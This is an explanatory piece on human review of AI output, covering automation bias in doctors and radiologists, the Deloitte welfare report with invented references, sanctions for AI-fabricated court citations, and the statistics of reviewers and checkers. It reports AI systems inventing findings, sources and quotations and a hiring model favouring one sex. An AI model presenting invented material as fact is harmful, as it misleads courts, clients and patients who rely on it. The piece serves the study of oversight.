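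Lawyers are responsible for a filing even when they have little time to review it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief that cited authorities invented by AI. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

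The reviewer needs the authority to reject an output. If approving takes one click and rejecting means explaining a delay to a manager, a tired reviewer will probably approve doubtful answers.

### Reading an answer and checking its source

Companies may use "human review" to describe two different tasks: an expert checking sources and a user reading an answer. The user can notice contradictions and claims that conflict with what they already know, but not invented details about an unfamiliar subject.

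Sam Illingworth, an academic, asked Anthropic's Claude to summarise a research paper he had written. Claude wrote that the paper proved poetry improves memory by 27%. The paper analysed poems about environmental change from community workshops and did not study memory. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), Illingworth writes that he caught the error only because the paper was his, and that a precise figure like 27% makes a sentence seem to have been checked.

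Illingworth now asks for the original source of any fact he wants to repeat, which he says takes about two minutes. The reader then has to open that source outside the chat, because a model can invent a source as easily as a finding.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users are more likely to defer to an AI system when its output is hard to confirm independently. It adds that showing reasons for a recommendation does not consistently help, and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations.

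### Overreliance in the GPT-4 system card

OpenAI uses the term overreliance for trusting and depending on a model so much that mistakes go unnoticed. Users may stop looking for errors, supervise the model less closely than the task requires, or use it in fields they don't know well enough to spot a mistake. They may also lose the skills they need to check its work. OpenAI found GPT-4's false statements more convincing than those of earlier GPT models, partly because of its authoritative tone and partly because the false statements often appeared among accurate details.

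The system card warns that hallucinations can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because users who find it right on subjects they know come to trust it on subjects they don't. Suppose an older model gives 200 wrong answers in 1,000, and a wary reader catches 80% of them, which leaves 40 errors. A newer model gives only 50 wrong answers, but the reader now trusts it and catches 10% of them, which leaves 45 errors, five more than before.

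Some of OpenAI's early studies suggested that hedging could increase overreliance, because users come to trust a model that seems cautious. OpenAI also warned that users may pay less attention to the hedging over time.

Hedges are useful only if they appear on the answers that are wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong and the model hedges on 30 at random. On average, three of the wrong answers will carry a hedge. A reader who trusts answers without a hedge will accept the other seven.

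OpenAI gave no figures from these early studies, so the size of the effect is unknown. It advised developers to document what their systems can and cannot do, to tell users to evaluate answers critically, and to avoid implying that the model is human. OpenAI also changed GPT-4's refusals, as described earlier, partly to stop users from disregarding them.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors would catch errors in advice from GPT-4o. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically.

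Between June and August 2025, each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical resources. Half of the doctors got correct recommendations for every case. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors then scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in.

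| | Correct advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. These scores cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted GPT-4o. Some doctors may therefore never have read the wrong advice, and the effect on those who did may be even larger.

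The trial was small, and half of the second group's recommendations were wrong, probably far more than a doctor would see in practice. It also had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice harmed the doctors' work compared with right advice, but not that they would have done better without GPT-4o.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

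| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so an employer who looked only at those cases could not have told which radiologists would resist a wrong suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly. The experiment did not use a language model, and according to the review, its figures should not be applied directly to practice.

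### A friendly tone and a button to verify

A chatbot's conversational style can also lead ordinary users to trust a false answer. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had 477 people ask a question of what they believed was a new AI health assistant. It gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, in either a more or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people who got the more conversational version found the information more credible.

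The researchers also tried three ways of prompting users to verify the information. Some people saw only a small icon warning that it might be wrong, some could click a button to check it, and others had to click a button before going on. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims.

Nearly half of the people given a choice verified the information. Some of them may already have been more sceptical, so the results for the optional button probably overstate its effect. Requiring everyone to click avoids this problem, but outside an experiment people might learn to click without reading.

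### Doctors who ignore right advice, and what helps

A reviewer can also make a system less accurate by rejecting correct answers. In a trial published in 2024, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use ordinary resources, and half could also use GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

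The doctors with GPT-4 could therefore have gained much more from it than they did, so adding a reviewer to a model doesn't necessarily combine the strengths of both. This result doesn't justify removing the doctor from a hospital's process, because written cases supply the facts that a doctor normally has to find out from the patient.

Later trials were more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that GPT-4 produced a modest improvement in a trial on patient care. It also cites work suggesting larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI or work through the diagnosis with the model. Training may help doctors use good advice more than it protects them from bad advice, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of it and still followed GPT-4o's errors.

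More specific warnings can help when the advice is bad. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. All the doctors could consult recommendations for six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

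The doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be slight or substantial. The trial tested both kinds of warning together, so it cannot show which one helped. The case-by-case rating seems more promising because it directs a doctor's limited time to the doubtful recommendations. But if all three models shared a misconception, the rating could mislead the doctor by showing a green light beside a wrong answer.

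### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, part of the government's system for enforcing welfare rules. The department wanted independent advice on whether the underlying system worked as intended. It published Deloitte's final report, which was dated 4 July 2025 and cost about A$440,000 (US$290,000).

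Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that some references in Deloitte's report did not exist and alerted journalists, according to Fortune (2025). On 22 August, the department passed a journalist's questions to Deloitte and asked for an answer the same day.

The questions named two works attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of which the report cited on five pages. Crawford confirmed that neither existed. The invented titles were plausible because she had written blog posts with similar titles and a book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*. An article credited to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist. The report cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. According to the journalist, the report used the article, a case against excessive conditions on welfare, to justify a principle of software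 design.

The department demanded a check of every reference and a personal assurance that Deloitte would verify the report before sending it back. Deloitte apologised and described the errors as poorly transcribed citations. On 2 September, it told a different department, the Department of Finance, that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. It said the tools had probably contributed to the errors.

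The employment department complained that Deloitte had never told it this. The department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code, but not for preparing references. In a letter dated 8 September, it asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price. According to the letter, Deloitte admitted that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI.

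Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a review of the whole report, and the firm delivered a corrected version on 26 September. The department put it online a week later. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reports that the original contained three nonexistent academic references and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. In the new version, Deloitte deleted more than a dozen references and footnotes to nonexistent works. The firm agreed to a partial refund but maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations.

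The corrected report disclosed that a set of tools based on GPT-4o was used, as BusinessNow.mt reported. But Deloitte wrote in its letter that the department hosted those tools and they supported the technical part of the review. The released letters do not name the tool that prepared the citations, so they do not show that GPT-4o invented the references.

Deloitte and the department both had the chance to find the errors before publication. A reviewer could have spotted a problem just by looking up Crawford's books in a library catalogue. The mistake about Carney's argument would have been harder to find, because the reviewer would have had to read the article.

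### Invented citations in court filings

A court filing gets an unusually hostile review because the opposing lawyers gain if they find a mistake. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim against an airline. Their filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the decisions, the two lawyers submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated.

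In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge named on an invented opinion. He penalized them for the original error, for failing in their duty to ensure that their filings were accurate, and for defending the false cases after others had questioned them.

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court cases involving material invented by AI. It mainly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, and generally leaves out mere allegations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026.

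The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had found 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and he does not consider the total very high.

The recent figures may rise as he finds more decisions. The database also includes only errors that somebody noticed. An invented case is fairly easy to expose, but a quick search can miss a false description of a real one. If newer models invent fewer cases but misdescribe more real ones, the count could fall faster than the number of errors.

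The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one of them, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 cases across the United Kingdom by late October, including suspected ones.

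Most of the people responsible for this year's errors in British courts had no lawyer, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). They have no expert to check their citations before filing. But professionals make the same mistake, and the report describes a senior crown prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case, apparently from an AI answer to an internet search.

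### The duty to verify

Courts hold the person who files a document responsible for what it cites, whichever tool produced it. Some now state this explicitly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

A lawyer can confirm that a cited case exists by searching for its name in a legal database. Checking quotations from the case and claims about what the court decided takes more work, because the lawyer has to find each quotation in the opinion and read enough of the opinion to understand the decision.

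In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who did not do this even after a warning. His filing cited real cases but attributed fake quotations to them. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. He headed the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had its own rules on AI and had trained over 200 staff. The court made him pay $2,500 himself but did not penalize the firm.

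Other penalties have been heavier. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing clients in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs after he relied on false citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, November 2026) reports that the court banned the lawyer over a submission full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes.

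These penalties give lawyers a strong reason to check, but they come after the error has reached the court. They also depend on an opponent or a judge checking for errors. A company's internal report or a patient's notes may never have a reader who does that.

### Why a single reviewer misses bias across cases

Many biases appear only when cases are compared, but a reviewer normally sees one case at a time. For example, a manager who read Claude 4 Sonnet's reasons for rejecting Todd Baker would not know that it had accepted the same résumé from Tamika Williams.

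Reading more cases helps less than one might expect. In the hiring audit used as an example earlier, the model recommended 43% of the male versions and 41% of the female versions. Suppose a manager reviews the model's decisions on 20 men and 20 women. On average, it will have recommended 8.6 of the men and 8.2 of the women, a difference of less than half a person. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

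√(0.43 × 0.57/20 + 0.41 × 0.59/20) = 0.156

or about 16 percentage points. Chance differences between the two groups will therefore usually be much larger than the 2-point bias. The applicants' qualifications differ too, which makes the bias even harder to see.

The manager could also overestimate the bias. If the model recommended 11 of the men and 6 of the women in this small group, it would look strongly biased, although chance could explain most of the gap. Detecting a small bias requires the statistical audits described earlier. The reviewer's job is to record each decision, including any that overrule the model, so that an auditor can later compare the groups and test whether the reviewer's own corrections favour one of them.

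### How a checker and a reviewer combine

Organisations often put a reviewer after an automatic checker. How much the reviewer adds depends on whether the two miss the same errors.

In a hypothetical example, a model makes 100 false statements and a checker catches 60. A reviewer then reads all the statements. If the reviewer catches half of the remaining 40, 20 errors are left. But the checker may have missed those 40 because they are especially plausible, and they may fool the reviewer for the same reason. If the reviewer catches only a fifth of them, 32 are left.

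Both reviewers could look equally good when tested alone:

| | Of the 60 the checker caught | Of the 40 the checker missed | Total caught alone | Errors left after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with independent mistakes | 30 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Reviewer fooled by the same errors | 42 | 8 | 50 | 32 |

Each catches 50 of the 100 false statements without the checker's help. The second reviewer does better on the obvious errors, which the checker has already caught, and worse on the ones that matter here. The number left is

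errors × (1 − c) × (1 − r)

where *c* is the share the checker catches and *r* is the share of the *missed* errors that the reviewer catches. Using the reviewer's overall rate of 50% for *r* would give 20 in both rows, which is 12 too few for the second.

The result also depends on the reviewer accepting all the checker's correct flags. If the reviewer wrongly dismissed 10 of the 60, 42 errors would remain in the second row, more than the 40 the checker would have left on its own. This could happen if most flags were false alarms and the reviewer had got used to dismissing them.

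A reviewer who uses different evidence from the checker is more likely to catch the errors it missed. If the checker compares an answer with retrieved passages, the reviewer could open the full documents and look for exceptions or later changes. To measure *r*, the organisation should test reviewers on a mix of true statements and errors that got past its checker, giving them no more time than they normally have.
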